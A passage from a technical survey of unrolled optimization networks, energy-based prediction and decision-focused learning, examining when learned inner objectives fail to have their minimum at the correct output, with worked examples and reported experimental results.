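The comparison was repeated on a five-layer network that fills in the missing centre of face photographs. Its inner objective combines the error on the visible pixels with a penalty on implausible images, computed by a learned generative model. The constrained and unconstrained versions restored clean inputs about equally well, but the constrained one deteriorated more slowly as noise increased. The evidence about descent is less clear here, because each layer has its own generative model and could in principle lower the penalty by changing how it measures plausibility.

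For optimization problems with constraints of their own, descent conditions improved the final answer too. Hadou and Ribeiro (2026), in *Unrolled Neural Networks for Constrained Optimization*, trained one network to find the best solution for given multipliers and a second to find the best multipliers. Without the conditions, both networks wandered and the second missed its optimum. With them, the pair came substantially closer. The second network consults the first at every layer, which may be why bad intermediate steps did more damage here than in LISTA. (Randomly varying the number of inner steps during training is another way to keep a network from relying on its last layer.)

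### Descent guaranteed for every input

These conditions hold only on average, and only as far as training succeeds. An earlier design by Moeller, Möllenhoff and Cremers (2019), in *Controlling Neural Networks via Energy Dissipation*, enforces descent while the network is running. The inner objective, or energy, is typically the squared mismatch between the measurements and what the current image would have produced. At each step, the network proposes a direction d for the update z − τd. A final layer with no learned parameters then adds just enough of the gradient to d to ensure that

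$$\langle d, \nabla E(z)\rangle \;\ge\; \zeta\,\|\nabla E(z)\| ,$$

where ζ is now a fixed positive number. A small enough step along d must then lower E, so the procedure shortens the step size τ until E falls sufficiently. The energy cannot rise, whatever the input and whatever the network has learned. If E is strictly convex, the procedure converges to its minimizer.

Moeller and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a simulated X-ray scan of a walnut. They trained networks on the normal walnut, then tested them on a scan of a walnut with a small blob added. An ordinary network produced a very clean image without the blob, although the blob was visible in the measurements, while the energy-dissipating network kept it. In a test that enlarged images fourfold, their method reduced the squared mismatch with the input from 0.43 to 0.013 on one standard set of images and slightly improved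 the usual quality score, from 27.22 to 27.74 decibels. On 50 easy Sudoku puzzles, using an energy that measures how far a grid is from obeying the rules, the energy-dissipating network solved 52%, compared with 4% for an ordinary network and 2% for gradient descent.

On the scans, image quality peaked within five to ten steps, well above what gradient descent achieved, then declined as the procedure converged to the same minimizer that gradient descent finds. The best image came from stopping early because guaranteed descent, like a worst-case guarantee, does not change the objective gap. But when the task is to enlarge an image, many large images match the small one exactly, so the energy has many minimizers and the network's training can determine which one it reaches.

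### Transformers that must lower the task loss

Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues applied layerwise conditions to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors called tokens, roughly one per word, and each layer uses an operation called attention to update every token with information from the others. The layers had to lower the outer objective itself. In the text classifiers, a small readout shared by all layers turned the tokens after any layer into a prediction, and the average loss of that prediction had to be at most 1 − α times the loss one layer earlier. Training used the same multiplier method as before, with some slack for conditions that the network could not meet.

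Some transformers have an inner objective. Yang, Huang and Wipf (2022), in *Transformers from an Optimization Perspective*, constructed an energy function whose descent steps closely resemble transformer layers. Porras-Valenzuela and colleagues included this architecture in their experiments but did not constrain its energy. They expect the energy to fall by construction, but note that learned weights may not meet the conditions this requires. Their experiments therefore test whether steady progress on the outer objective helps, but not whether lowering an inner objective does.

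The experiments covered classifying film reviews and pairs of sentences, fine-tuning the language model Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions, and removing noise from surveillance video. The clearest gains were for RoBERTa, a 24-layer language model, on film reviews. Without the conditions, its loss stayed high until the last few layers and spiked at the nineteenth. When noise was well above the training level, the strictest conditions raised accuracy from 65% to over 75%, while accuracy on familiar inputs fell by less than 0.3%. For Llama, an AI judge preferred the constrained model's answers 50% of the time on clean inputs (a tie) and 69.93% of the time under heavy noise. The gains were smaller for sentence pairs, and the transformer with an energy function gained little on either text task.

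The video results were more mixed. In the main comparison, the constrained networks handled unfamiliar noise better in five of nine cases, about equally well in three and slightly worse in one. Across all 105 combinations of network, dataset, depth and training noise, four constrained networks had average errors above 100, while their unconstrained counterparts had errors between 13 and 21. Some unconstrained networks also did badly, but none had an error above 64. The researchers attribute the constrained networks' high errors to training that ended before the conditions held, which a user can detect by checking the loss after each layer.

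The condition adds negligible computation, so its main drawbacks are the need to tune new settings and the risk of a failed run. It seems worthwhile only for systems that will receive noisy inputs. It also does not guarantee that the loss falls at every step for every input. In a RoBERTa model that had to cut its average loss by 20% per layer, the loss on individual reviews fell in only 70.8% of steps.

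### CRATE, a transformer derived from an objective

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, tried to get descent from the formula of the layer, with no condition in training. Their network, CRATE, is an image classifier whose layers approximate steps that lower

$$\lambda\|Z\|_0 + R^c(Z;U) - R(Z), \qquad R(Z) = \tfrac12\log\det\!\Big(I + \tfrac{d}{N\epsilon^2}Z^\top Z\Big).$$

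Z contains N tokens with d entries each. R(Z) estimates the information needed to record them to precision ϵ, and it grows as the tokens spread out. R^c adds up the same estimate within each of several learned subspaces, whose directions are given by U, and ‖Z‖₀ counts the non-zero entries. The objective is low when the tokens are compact within each subspace, spread out overall, and sparse. Yu and colleagues call its negative the sparse rate reduction.

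Each layer takes an attention step, intended as a gradient step on R^c, and then an ISTA step that makes the tokens sparse. Training on the classification loss adjusts each layer's subspaces separately, so the layers do not share one fixed objective. The same is true of a LISTA with separate weights for each layer.

Yu and colleagues measured R^c and the share of non-zero entries after each layer, using ImageNet images. Both mostly fell with depth in trained networks, and untrained networks lowered them less. CRATE reached 70.8% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for a standard transformer of similar size. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) repeats the finding that each layer consistently lowers both measures.

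Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found an error in the attention step. R^c is a sum of terms ½ log μ, where each μ is at least 1 and grows as the tokens spread out. Near μ = 1, log μ is approximately (μ − 1) − ½(μ − 1)². The derivation of the attention step drops the linear part and keeps only the quadratic part, −½(μ − 1)². As μ goes from 1.5 to 2, log μ rises from 0.41 to 0.69, but the quadratic part falls from −0.125 to −0.5. Lowering the quadratic part therefore increases μ and raises R^c. In a simulation with random tokens and attention steps only, R^c rose at all twelve layers, whereas using the exact gradient lowered it.

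Whole layers were better at lowering the objective, perhaps because the ISTA step also compresses the tokens. In untrained networks on small images, the full objective fell over roughly the first nine of twelve layers and then rose. Hu and colleagues also found that its value at nearly every layer rose as training went on, even though the networks were getting better at classification. They suggest that untrained networks compress away useful information and that training restores it.

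The higher value suggests drift but does not prove that the output has moved away from the minimizer, because the subspaces in U also change during training and the lowest achievable value may change with them. The result also conflicts with Yu and colleagues' report that training improves the optimization. They used larger images and left out R(Z), which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Whether a lower objective goes with better generalization

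Hu and colleagues compared four versions of the network, which differ only in the attention step:

| Version | Attention step | Accuracy, 10 classes | Accuracy, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | As derived, raises R^c | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| CRATE-N | Sign reversed, to lower R^c | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| CRATE-T | As derived, with the output matrix transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| CRATE | As derived, with a freely learned output matrix | 86.67% | 62.40% |

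Reversing the sign made the step consistent with the objective and improved accuracy by almost five points on the ten-class task. The two versions without the derived output matrix were more accurate still. CRATE has more parameters than the others, but CRATE-T has the same number as CRATE-N. Even replacing the output matrix with the identity, which has no basis in the objective, gave 83.18% accuracy.

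They then trained 64 networks to the same training loss and checked whether those with a lower inner objective also had a smaller gap between training and validation loss. The rank correlation was 0.445 for narrow networks and 0.407 for wide ones, higher than for any other measure they tried. At 0.445, the objective ranked about 72% of pairs of networks correctly. Differences between the four designs could account for part of this association.

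Lowering the objective directly is a better test of cause, and it had little effect on accuracy. Adding the last layer's objective to the training loss raised accuracy on the ten-class task from 86.67% to 86.79% for CRATE and from 76.87% to 77.61% for CRATE-C. Applying the same penalty to a randomly chosen layer at each step made all four versions worse.

All these tests used validation images from the same source as the training images. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) argues that reliable prediction in new environments needs information beyond the coding-rate objective from which CRATE's objective developed.

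## Learned energy functions whose minimum is not the answer

Training shapes nearly the whole objective in a structured prediction energy network, whereas in CRATE it only filled in the subspaces of an inner objective whose form the designers chose. A neural network takes an input x and a candidate output y and returns a single number, the energy E(y; x). To predict, the system starts with a guess for y and changes it step by step to lower the energy. This design suits outputs whose parts have to fit together, such as the pixels of an image or the roles of the words in a sentence. Scoring a complete candidate can be easier than producing a good one in a single pass, and designers can add terms to the energy for rules they already know.

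### Training an energy through its own descent

In *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017) unrolled a fixed number of gradient steps on the energy and backpropagated the error of the final output into the weights of the energy network. Each inner step contains a gradient, so the outer gradient involves second derivatives, which they approximated from the difference between gradients at two nearby points.

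An earlier training method searched for wrong outputs whose energy was too low relative to the correct output's, then corrected the energy function. The search was unreliable when the energy function was complicated, and any output it missed provided no training signal. Unrolling avoids this problem because its training loss depends on the energy function only through the output that the descent reaches. For the same reason, the loss does not directly constrain where the minimum is.

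Belanger and colleagues found it important to use the same number of descent steps, T, in training and testing. They acknowledged that with a small T the descent has not converged, so the network may not be minimizing its energy at all, but they thought this acceptable if the predictions were accurate.

One of their tasks was to remove noise from depth camera images. Their best network scored 40.4 decibels, compared with 36.3 for an earlier unrolled method with a simpler image model. Networks with three inner steps did better than networks with twenty, which often made the images too smooth. They trained the two kinds of network separately, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a trained three-step network kept descending. It does suggest that short procedures train well, perhaps because shallow networks are easier to train.

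The other task was to label who did what to whom in a sentence. With ten inner steps, the energy network reached 80.7 on newspaper text like its training data, against 80.0 for a simpler model that scores each label separately. On text from a different source, it reached 69.4, slightly below the simpler model's 69.9. The researchers blamed overfitting, because the part of the energy that scores all the labels together has many parameters.

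The paper also tested energies that were convex in y, so that descent could not get stuck in a poor local minimum. These scored 80.3 on the newspaper text but failed at cleaning images, because the usual way of guaranteeing convexity rules out the negative weights that a network needs to detect edges.

### A regression task small enough to plot

Amos and Yarats (2020), in *The Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method*, tested where the minimum of such an energy ends up. They mainly studied planning with learned costs, but they included a toy problem with one input and one output, which let them plot the entire energy function.

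The task was to learn the function x·sin(x) for x between 0 and 2π. A single network computed the energy of each pair of x and y. Every prediction started at y = 0 and took ten gradient steps of size 0.1. The outer objective was the squared difference between the result and x·sin(x).

Amos and Yarats trained a second energy network in the same way but with a different inner optimizer. The cross-entropy method draws random candidates from a bell curve, keeps those with the lowest energy, fits a new bell curve to them, and repeats. Each candidate is either kept or discarded, which blocks backpropagation. In their differentiable cross-entropy method (DCEM), they replaced this choice with weights between 0 and 1 that vary smoothly with the energy. In this experiment, DCEM ran for ten rounds of 100 candidates, and the weights in each round added up to ten.

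Both networks reached the same training loss, but their energy functions looked very different. With DCEM, the low-energy region followed the curve x·sin(x) and had local minima around the correct outputs. With gradient descent, the energy sloped from the starting point towards the answer, but the answer was not generally at a minimum.

Amos and Yarats then changed the number of inner steps without retraining, using three networks of each kind with different random initializations. The gradient-descent networks' predictions quickly became unreasonable as the number of steps moved away from ten.

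### Why the outer loss does not require a minimum

With ten steps of size 0.1 from zero, the output is −0.1 times the sum of the ten slopes along the way. If the target is f, any energy whose slopes add up to −10f gives an outer loss of zero. Here are three such energies for a target of 1:

| Energy | Location of minimum | Output after 5 steps | After 10 steps (as trained) | After 20 steps | After many steps |
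|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −y | none | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | grows without limit |
| ½(y − 1.535)² | 1.535 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.35 | 1.535 |
| 5(y − 1)² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first energy has no minimum, so descent never finishes. For the second, the solution gap and the objective gap are both 0.535 and cancel, as in the two-step example of the first section. Only the third has its minimum at the target. All three have an outer loss of zero, so minimizing that loss does not favor the third.

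The first energy even solves the whole task. If E(y; x) = −y·x·sin(x), the slope in y is always −x·sin(x), and ten steps of size 0.1 add up to exactly x·sin(x). After twenty steps, every prediction is twice the correct value. The network predicts perfectly at ten steps, although someone who took this energy to be its real objective would expect enormous outputs. The answer is the distance y travels, which depends on both the slope and the number of steps the designers fixed.

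The cross-entropy method cannot use slopes in this way. In its original form, it only ranks the candidates, so making the energy twice as steep changes neither the selection nor the output. To change the prediction, training has to change which values of y have low energy. DCEM's smooth weights depend on the energy values, but Amos and Yarats usually rescaled those values in every round, which removes most of the effect of steepness.

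In *NOVAS*, Exarchos, Pereira and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment using code from Amos. Unrolled gradient descent again reached a very low loss with an energy function that did not reflect the true relationship, and it again failed when they changed the settings of the inner optimization after training. They described the inner optimization as faulty and suggested that the energy network had learned to compensate for it. They considered the result closer to ordinary regression than to energy-based prediction.

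Their own inner optimizer, NOVAS, also draws candidates from a bell curve, but moves its centre towards a weighted average of all of them. Training with it produced low energies around the correct outputs whether they backpropagated through all ten steps or only the last one, which suggests that sampling rather than the length of the backward pass made the difference. Using only the last step was also about five times as fast as DCEM.

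The two groups disagree slightly about how far sampling solves the problem. Exarchos and colleagues report that DCEM does not overfit to its number of steps. Amos and Yarats warn that their own method, DCEM, can also overfit to its settings, in less obvious ways. For example, a bell curve that narrows at a particular rate could stop short of a minimum, just as gradient descent can. They also say they deliberately tested plain gradient descent, and that known tricks could have pushed its outputs towards minima.

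Neither experiment is evidence of drift, because both papers show the energy only after training. There is no reason to expect a randomly initialized energy to have minima at the correct outputs, so the mismatch was probably there from the beginning, and training lowered the outer loss without removing it.

### Restoring images by stopping early

In image restoration, training usually shapes only part of the energy. As in the earlier image-sharpening example, the energy is the sum of a fixed data term, which is the squared error on the measurements, and a learned regularizer, which penalizes images that look unnatural. The data term makes the energy less arbitrary than in the regression task, but the minimum can still be a worse image than one from an earlier step.

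Effland, Kobler and colleagues (2019), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Early Stopping Variational Methods for Image Restoration*, first demonstrated this without any learning. They cleaned a noisy photograph using the total variation regularizer, which penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. For each penalty weight, image quality peaked after some number of gradient steps and then fell. The best combination was a weight of 0.0474 and 26 steps. Further steps smoothed away fine textures and turned gradual changes in brightness into visible stairs.

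They then learned both the regularizer and the stopping time. If the steps are small, the image y(t) moves along a smooth path as the energy falls. The outer loss for one image is half the squared distance to the true image y\*, and its rate of change is

$$\frac{d}{dT}\,\tfrac12\|y(T)-y^*\|^2 = \big\langle y(T)-y^*,\; \dot y(T)\big\rangle .$$

At the best stopping time T, this quantity is zero, because the path has stopped getting closer to the true image y\* and has not yet started to move away. For a whole training set, the average over images must be zero. The path also stops approaching y\* if it reaches the energy's minimum, because it stops moving there. Training could therefore have produced a very long T and an energy whose minimum is the best image, but the learned stopping time was always finite, even when longer times were allowed.

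Effland and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between optimization errors and modelling errors, which correspond closely to the solution gap and the objective gap. Their regularizer, a set of learned filters, was too simple to describe natural images fully, so its minimum was some distance from the true image.

A richer regularizer did not remove the need to stop early. *Total Deep Variation for Linear Inverse Problems* (Kobler, Kunisch and colleagues, 2020) used a deep network with about 427,000 parameters as its regularizer. Separate versions were trained with different numbers of steps, with the learned stopping time divided equally among the steps. As the number of steps grew, the stopping time levelled off, so the extra steps mostly divided the same short path more finely. Image quality stopped improving beyond ten steps.

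On a standard set of photographs with medium noise, the method scored 29.37 decibels, compared with 29.38 for a competing network with more than a hundred times as many parameters. It also worked at other noise levels if the user first rescaled the image so that the noise had the strength seen in training. Its scores were then at most 0.21 decibels lower than with separate training for each level. Because the rescaling restores the training conditions, these results do not show how well the stopping time works on unfamiliar noise.

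A better model of images would not necessarily close the objective gap. Suppose the energy is a perfect model, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability of each image given the measurements. Its minimum is then the most probable image. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (Hertrich, Wong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all possible images, weighted by their probability. If a pixel is black (0) with probability 0.6 and white (1) with probability 0.4, the most probable value is 0, with an expected squared error of 0.4, while a value of 0.4 has an expected squared error of 0.24. Training a network on squared error can therefore move its output away from the minimum of even a perfect energy.

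### Training the minimum itself

Many researchers nevertheless want the output to be the minimizer, because a minimizer is easier to analyze mathematically and because the same regularizer can then work with different measuring devices. Hertrich and colleagues collected a range of learned regularizers in one software framework and evaluated them all by minimizing the full objective, regardless of how they had been trained.

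Some of the training methods in their comparison never solve the inner problem. They teach the regularizer to tell clean images from corrupted ones, for example, or to remove noise. Others solve the inner problem accurately and use implicit differentiation, and one of these adjusts the accuracy of the solver as training proceeds. Another group backpropagates through only the last few steps, and Hertrich and colleagues note that a single step often works well. They considered full unrolling impractical for their comparison because of its memory use, and they warn that a small number of steps does not necessarily get close to a minimizer. (Equilibrium models for image reconstruction also aim for a converged output.)

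For those who still want to unroll, they mention using a random number of steps and random starting points, which Amos and Yarats also suggest. The three energies in the table show why this could help. If training sometimes used five steps and sometimes twenty, the first two energies would have a positive loss, and only the third would still have zero loss. Starting at y = 1 instead of 0 would also reveal the problem with the first two, because ten steps would move y to 2 and 1.35 respectively.

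In principle, even a small variation in the number of steps would be enough. If the output is exactly right after both ten and eleven steps, the eleventh step did not move it. The gradient there must be zero, so with plain gradient descent no later step will move it either. In practice the loss is small but not zero, and the gradient can be too, so movement that makes little difference over a few steps can add up over hundreds.

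Simply using more steps is less reliable, because a linear energy with a gentle slope can reach the target after a thousand steps as precisely as a steeper one does after ten, even though neither has a minimum.

Longer unrolling also brings back a problem from the first section, that the unrolled derivative can move away from the minimizer's derivative before converging to it. Mehmood and colleagues explain this "curse of unrolling" by following the error from step to step. Write e_k for the distance between the output and the minimizer after k steps, and d_k for the error of the unrolled derivative compared with the derivative of the minimizer. If each step shrinks distances by a factor ρ, then

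$$d_{k+1} \le \rho\, d_k + \Gamma e_k ,$$

where Γ depends on how quickly the derivatives of the step change from place to place. Each step shrinks the old error but adds a new one, because it computes its derivatives at the current output instead of at the minimizer. The early steps are farthest from the minimizer, so they add the most.

With ρ = 0.9 and the other starting values set to 1, the bound on the derivative's error does not fall below its starting value until step 35. Backpropagating through only the last ten of those 35 steps gives a bound of 0.63. Starting each inner run from the previous training round's solution has a similar effect, because it avoids the distant early steps.

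This analysis assumes that every step moves closer to a single solution, which may not be true for a learned energy. The curse of unrolling also doesn't explain the failure on x·sin(x), because Amos and Yarats trained the output after ten steps, and unrolling gives the exact derivative of that output.

### Energy-Based Reasoners

*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these remedies in a network for solving puzzles. The network builds on energy-based transformers, a 2025 design that uses a transformer to assign an energy to a prediction, then improves the prediction by lowering that energy. The newer network assigns the energy to a hidden state instead, and a simple readout turns that state into an answer. The Sudoku version has only 1.8 million parameters.

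Each run starts from random noise. During training, the descent proceeds in segments, usually of 15 to 21 steps, with a random step size for each segment. Training also adds noise before every step and backpropagates through only the last seven steps of each segment. The outer loss covers the answers at all seven steps, so it penalizes an energy whose descent reaches the right answer and then moves away from it.

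A further term in the outer loss deals with convergence directly. Belanger and colleagues had suggested penalizing movement at the end of the descent, but left it to future work. Chen and colleagues measure the average relative change r of the hidden state over the last steps and turn it into a score,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\delta-r)/\kappa}},$$

which is close to 1 if the state has almost stopped moving and close to 0 if it is still changing quickly. (δ is a threshold and κ sets how sharp it is.) Training pushes p towards 1 when the answer is correct and towards 0 when it is wrong. It therefore rewards settling on right answers and moving on from wrong ones, which none of the earlier energy networks in this section had to do.

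On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles, the network got all 81 cells right in 99.4% of the 422,786 test puzzles with a single run each, compared with 97.9% for the best earlier method of the same general kind. Choosing the lowest-energy answer from five runs per puzzle raised this to 99.9%. The networks also solved nearly all the problems in two other tests, placing queens on a chessboard and colouring graphs, and found more of the valid solutions than earlier methods did.

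On Sudoku, the network solved more puzzles when the descent continued past the length used in training, which was at most four segments, or fewer than 80 steps. The share of test puzzles solved in a single run rose from 92.0% after 8 segments to 96.8% after 16, 98.7% after 32 and 99.4% after 64, or more than 1,300 steps. With x·sin(x), by contrast, the predictions became much less accurate when the number of steps changed. Some of the gain on Sudoku may come from the added noise, which gives the network more chances to leave a wrong answer, rather than from reaching lower energies.

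Other measurements suggest that a lower energy usually meant a better answer. Runs that solved the puzzle ended with lower energies and smaller gradients than runs that failed. Choosing the run with the lowest energy worked almost as well as choosing with the answer key, and better than choosing the most fully converged run. Stopping each run once its gradient became small kept accuracy at 99.4% and cut computation by a factor of about eleven.

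It is harder to say which remedy mattered most. In a simpler version that solved 98.96% of puzzles in one run, using a fixed step size lowered accuracy only to 97.59%. Removing the convergence term lowered it to 45.32%, but also left training with no way to decide when to stop a run. Replacing the term with a separate learned stopping signal gave 92.42%, so the convergence term probably accounts for the remaining six or seven points. Chen and colleagues did not test random step counts separately. Their test puzzles were of the same kinds as the training puzzles, so the results provide little evidence of how the energy behaves on other kinds.

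A network can converge to the right answer even when that answer does not have the lowest energy. In a maze task, the network had to mark the shortest path from start to goal. Its energy was the sum of contributions from the cells, and in one version training made the contributions of path cells negative. Each extra cell on the path then lowered the total, so long detours could have less energy than the shortest route. The problem did not arise in Sudoku, where every solution fills the same number of cells. Chen and colleagues corrected the maze energy by changing the formula so that no contribution could be negative, after which path cells had higher energies than open ones. The corrected network found a shortest path in 94.1% of the test mazes in a single run.

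## Optimization layers trained on the quality of decisions

The energy networks of the previous section could give good outputs without reaching a minimum, because training tuned the energy to a fixed number of descent steps. An optimization layer prevents this by solving its inner problem to high precision. The solution gap is then close to zero, so training can improve the output only by changing the inner problem. The learned objective can still be badly wrong even if it has the right minimizer.

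### Solving the inner problem exactly

Amos and Kolter (2017), in *OptNet*, built a layer whose output is the solution of a quadratic program:

$$\min_z\; \tfrac12 z^\top Qz + q^\top z \quad\text{subject to}\quad Az=b,\;\; Gz\le h .$$

Earlier layers can supply any of these matrices and vectors, and training can adjust them like other weights. In one test, the layer learned to solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles from examples of puzzles and solutions, without any information about the rules.

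Training needs the derivative of the solution. The implicit differentiation of the first section relied on the gradient being zero at the minimizer, but a constraint can hold the solution at a point where the gradient is not zero. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions cover this case by giving each constraint a multiplier, which measures how hard the constraint pushes back. For example, minimizing ½(z − θ)² subject to z ≤ 1 gives the equations

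$$z-\theta+\lambda=0, \qquad \lambda(z-1)=0,$$

with λ at least zero. Differentiating both with respect to θ gives

$$\frac{dz}{d\theta}+\frac{d\lambda}{d\theta}=1, \qquad (z-1)\frac{d\lambda}{d\theta}+\lambda\frac{dz}{d\theta}=0 .$$

If θ = 0.5, the solution is z = 0.5 with λ = 0, so dz/dθ = 1. If θ = 2, the solution is z = 1 with λ = 1, and dz/dθ = 0 because the constraint keeps z at 1. For larger problems, the derivatives come from a larger linear system of the same kind. Amos and Kolter's solver has already done most of the computation for that system when it finds the solution, so the backward pass needs almost no extra computation.

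*Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a much wider class of convex problems. A user writes the problem in ordinary mathematical notation, and the software translates it into a standard form, solves it and differentiates the optimality conditions. At points where no derivative exists, such as θ = 1 in the example, the software uses a least-squares approximation.

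### Learning costs from decisions

Decision-focused learning puts a solver after a network that predicts unknown costs, such as the travel time on each road. The solver picks the option with the lowest predicted cost, and training penalizes only the extra cost of a bad choice. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, defined this loss for problems with linear costs. In common notation it is

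$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c),$$

where c holds the true costs, ĉ the predicted ones, and w\* is the solver's choice for a given set of costs. The inner objective is the predicted cost, ĉᵀw. The outer objective is the loss ℓ, usually called regret. Donti, Amos and Kolter (2017), in *Task-based End-to-end Model Learning in Stochastic Optimization*, applied the same idea to decisions with random outcomes, such as scheduling power generation before demand is known. Their network predicts a probability distribution, and the solver minimizes the expected cost under it.

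With linear costs, a small change in the predictions usually leaves the solution unchanged, so the gradient of the regret is zero almost everywhere. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore trained on SPO+, a convex function that is never lower than the regret. Other researchers add a small quadratic penalty to the inner problem so that the solution changes smoothly with the predictions.

Regret can be zero even when the predicted costs are wrong. Suppose option A costs 3 and option B costs 4, but the network predicts 5 and 9. The predictions are too high by 2 and 5, but the solver still picks A, which is correct, so the regret is zero. There is no solution gap, because A has the lowest predicted cost, and no objective gap, because A is also the best choice under the outer objective. Any other pair of predictions that put A below B would also give zero regret.

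If option C is added with a known cost of 3.5, the solver compares 5, 9 and 3.5 and picks C, losing 0.5 because A's true cost is 3. The inner objective was wrong throughout training, but nobody could have discovered this by watching the network choose between A and B. Many other options would also have left the error hidden. For example, the solver would correctly reject C at a cost of 6 and correctly pick it at a cost of 2. Only a cost between 3 and 5 leads to a mistake, with a loss of up to 2.

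This kind of mismatch can arise without drift. A network that happened to predict 5 and 9 at initialization would keep predicting them, because its loss would already be zero.

Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, worked out which errors such training ignores. They assume that the inner objective is curved and that small changes in the predictions do not change which constraints bind. The gradient of the regret is then

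$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\ell = P(\hat c - c),$$

where the matrix P removes every part of the prediction error that only pushes against the binding constraints, and rescales the rest. In the example, the errors are 2 and 5. If a smoothed solver splits a purchase between A and B, the two shares must add up to 1, so the average error of 3.5 has no effect. Training works only on what is left, −1.5 and 1.5. If the solver buys only A, the constraint that B's share cannot go below zero binds as well, and nothing is left to correct.

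### The case for inaccurate costs

Donti and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect predictive model would also give the best decisions, but they argue that real models always make errors and that the task should determine which ones. For a self-driving car, mistaking a pedestrian for a tree matters more than mistaking a garbage can for a tree, but an ordinary training loss may penalize both errors equally.

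Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives an example of choosing between two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a measured condition x, such as the weather. The best-fitting straight line predicts this second cost fairly well overall, but choosing the route with the lower predicted cost means switching at x = 4, when the right place to switch is near x = 1. Using a line that fits much worse moves the switch close to 1 and leads to almost optimal decisions.

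The advantage of training on decisions depends on the model being misspecified, meaning no setting of its parameters matches the truth, as when a straight line has to represent a curve. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan, 2025) proves that training on decisions then improves the two largest terms of the regret. When the model is nearly well specified, ordinary fitting can do better. Liu explains that decisions discard much of the information in the data, so a network trained only on decisions learns more slowly.

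The strongest example comes from investment. In *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, Lee, Bae and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict stock returns for a solver that balances return against risk. Their training loss combined squared error with regret. As they increased the weight on regret, regret fell but the predictions became less accurate. The networks increasingly overestimated the returns of stocks that the solver bought and underestimated the rest, biases that the researchers call "features, not flaws".

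Training on a mixture of squared error and regret gave the best risk-adjusted return in six of eight combinations of stock index and risk preference, and training on regret alone gave the best return in the other two. Each mixture was used to train a separate network, so the comparison shows how the mismatch depends on the outer objective, but not how it develops during training.

The biases can cause problems even when the task stays the same. Wang and Hasuike (2026), in *Decision-Induced Ranking Explains Prediction Inflation and Excessive Turnover in SPO-Based Portfolio Optimization*, found that networks trained with SPO+ predicted monthly returns far larger than any realistic forecast. They describe these predictions as scores that induce decisions. In portfolios of Dow Jones companies, monthly turnover was about 95%, even when they raised the solver's risk aversion from 0.1 to 50.

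The solver ranks each stock by its predicted return minus a term for risk and a term for trading costs. If the predicted returns are many times too large, the other two terms have little effect, which probably explains why increasing risk aversion did not help. The outer objective may also encourage heavy trading, because it compares each portfolio with the best one in hindsight, which would switch to each month's winners. Wang and Hasuike suggest limiting the predictions to a realistic range and moving only part of the way to each new portfolio.

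### When the constraints change

The main objection to inaccurate costs is that they work only for the decisions the network was trained on. Lee and colleagues tested this in a 2026 paper, using a 5×5 street grid. A linear network predicted the cost of each of 40 streets from five features, and a solver found the cheapest route from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The true costs were polynomials of the features, so a higher degree made the linear network more misspecified. They then changed the task to routes from the bottom left to the top right, without retraining the network.

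The table shows the average regret as a percentage of the best possible cost. PEAR, the researchers' own method, trains on the filtered error.

| Training method | Degree 2, same direction | Degree 2, new direction | Degree 8, same direction | Degree 8, new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.14% | 0.14% | 15.4% | 14.0% |
| SPO+ | 0.12% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 43.4% |
| PEAR | 0.10% | 0.32% | 4.2% | 21.4% |

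At degree 8, SPO+ cut regret by more than two thirds on familiar routes but had three times the regret of the accurate predictor on the new ones. At degree 2, training on decisions could barely reduce regret, and SPO+ still did far worse when the direction changed.

The layout of the grid suggests how this can happen. Suppose the network overestimates the two streets leading into a junction, from the left and from above, by 1 each, and underestimates the two leading out, to the right and downwards, by 1 each. Every training route through the junction uses one street of each kind, so the errors cancel and don't affect the regret. A new route might enter from the left and leave upwards. If the network reuses its predictions when a street's direction reverses, it overestimates that route by 2 and underestimates by 2 a route that enters from below and leaves to the right. Squared error penalizes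 all four mistakes from the start. To keep training from stalling, PEAR adds back a little of the error it filters out, which may be one reason it did better than SPO+.

Results on other tasks were mixed. In a knapsack problem, where the solver chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, the researchers tightened the limit from 50% to 30% of the total weight. At degree 8, regret was then 4.3% for squared error, 2.0% for SPO+ and 1.6% for PEAR. They suggest that this task depends mostly on ranking the items, which decision-focused training learns well. In a portfolio task, a network trained through an OptNet layer had slightly lower regret than the accurate predictor under the original rules, 87.9% against 90.8%. When the rules also allowed bets against each stock of up to a tenth of the portfolio, the OptNet network had higher regret, 129.3% against 119.9%.

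Offering more varied choices during training should reduce the problem. In the earlier example, suppose each training case also included option C at a random price drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. If the network predicts a cost of p for A and a higher cost for B, the solver makes a mistake whenever C's price falls between p and A's true cost of 3. The average regret is (p − 3)²/20, so training on regret becomes the same as training on A's squared error. Training would still not correct B's prediction of 9, because B is never the best choice while A is available. Training on accuracy prepares the network for every alternative, including many that will never come up.

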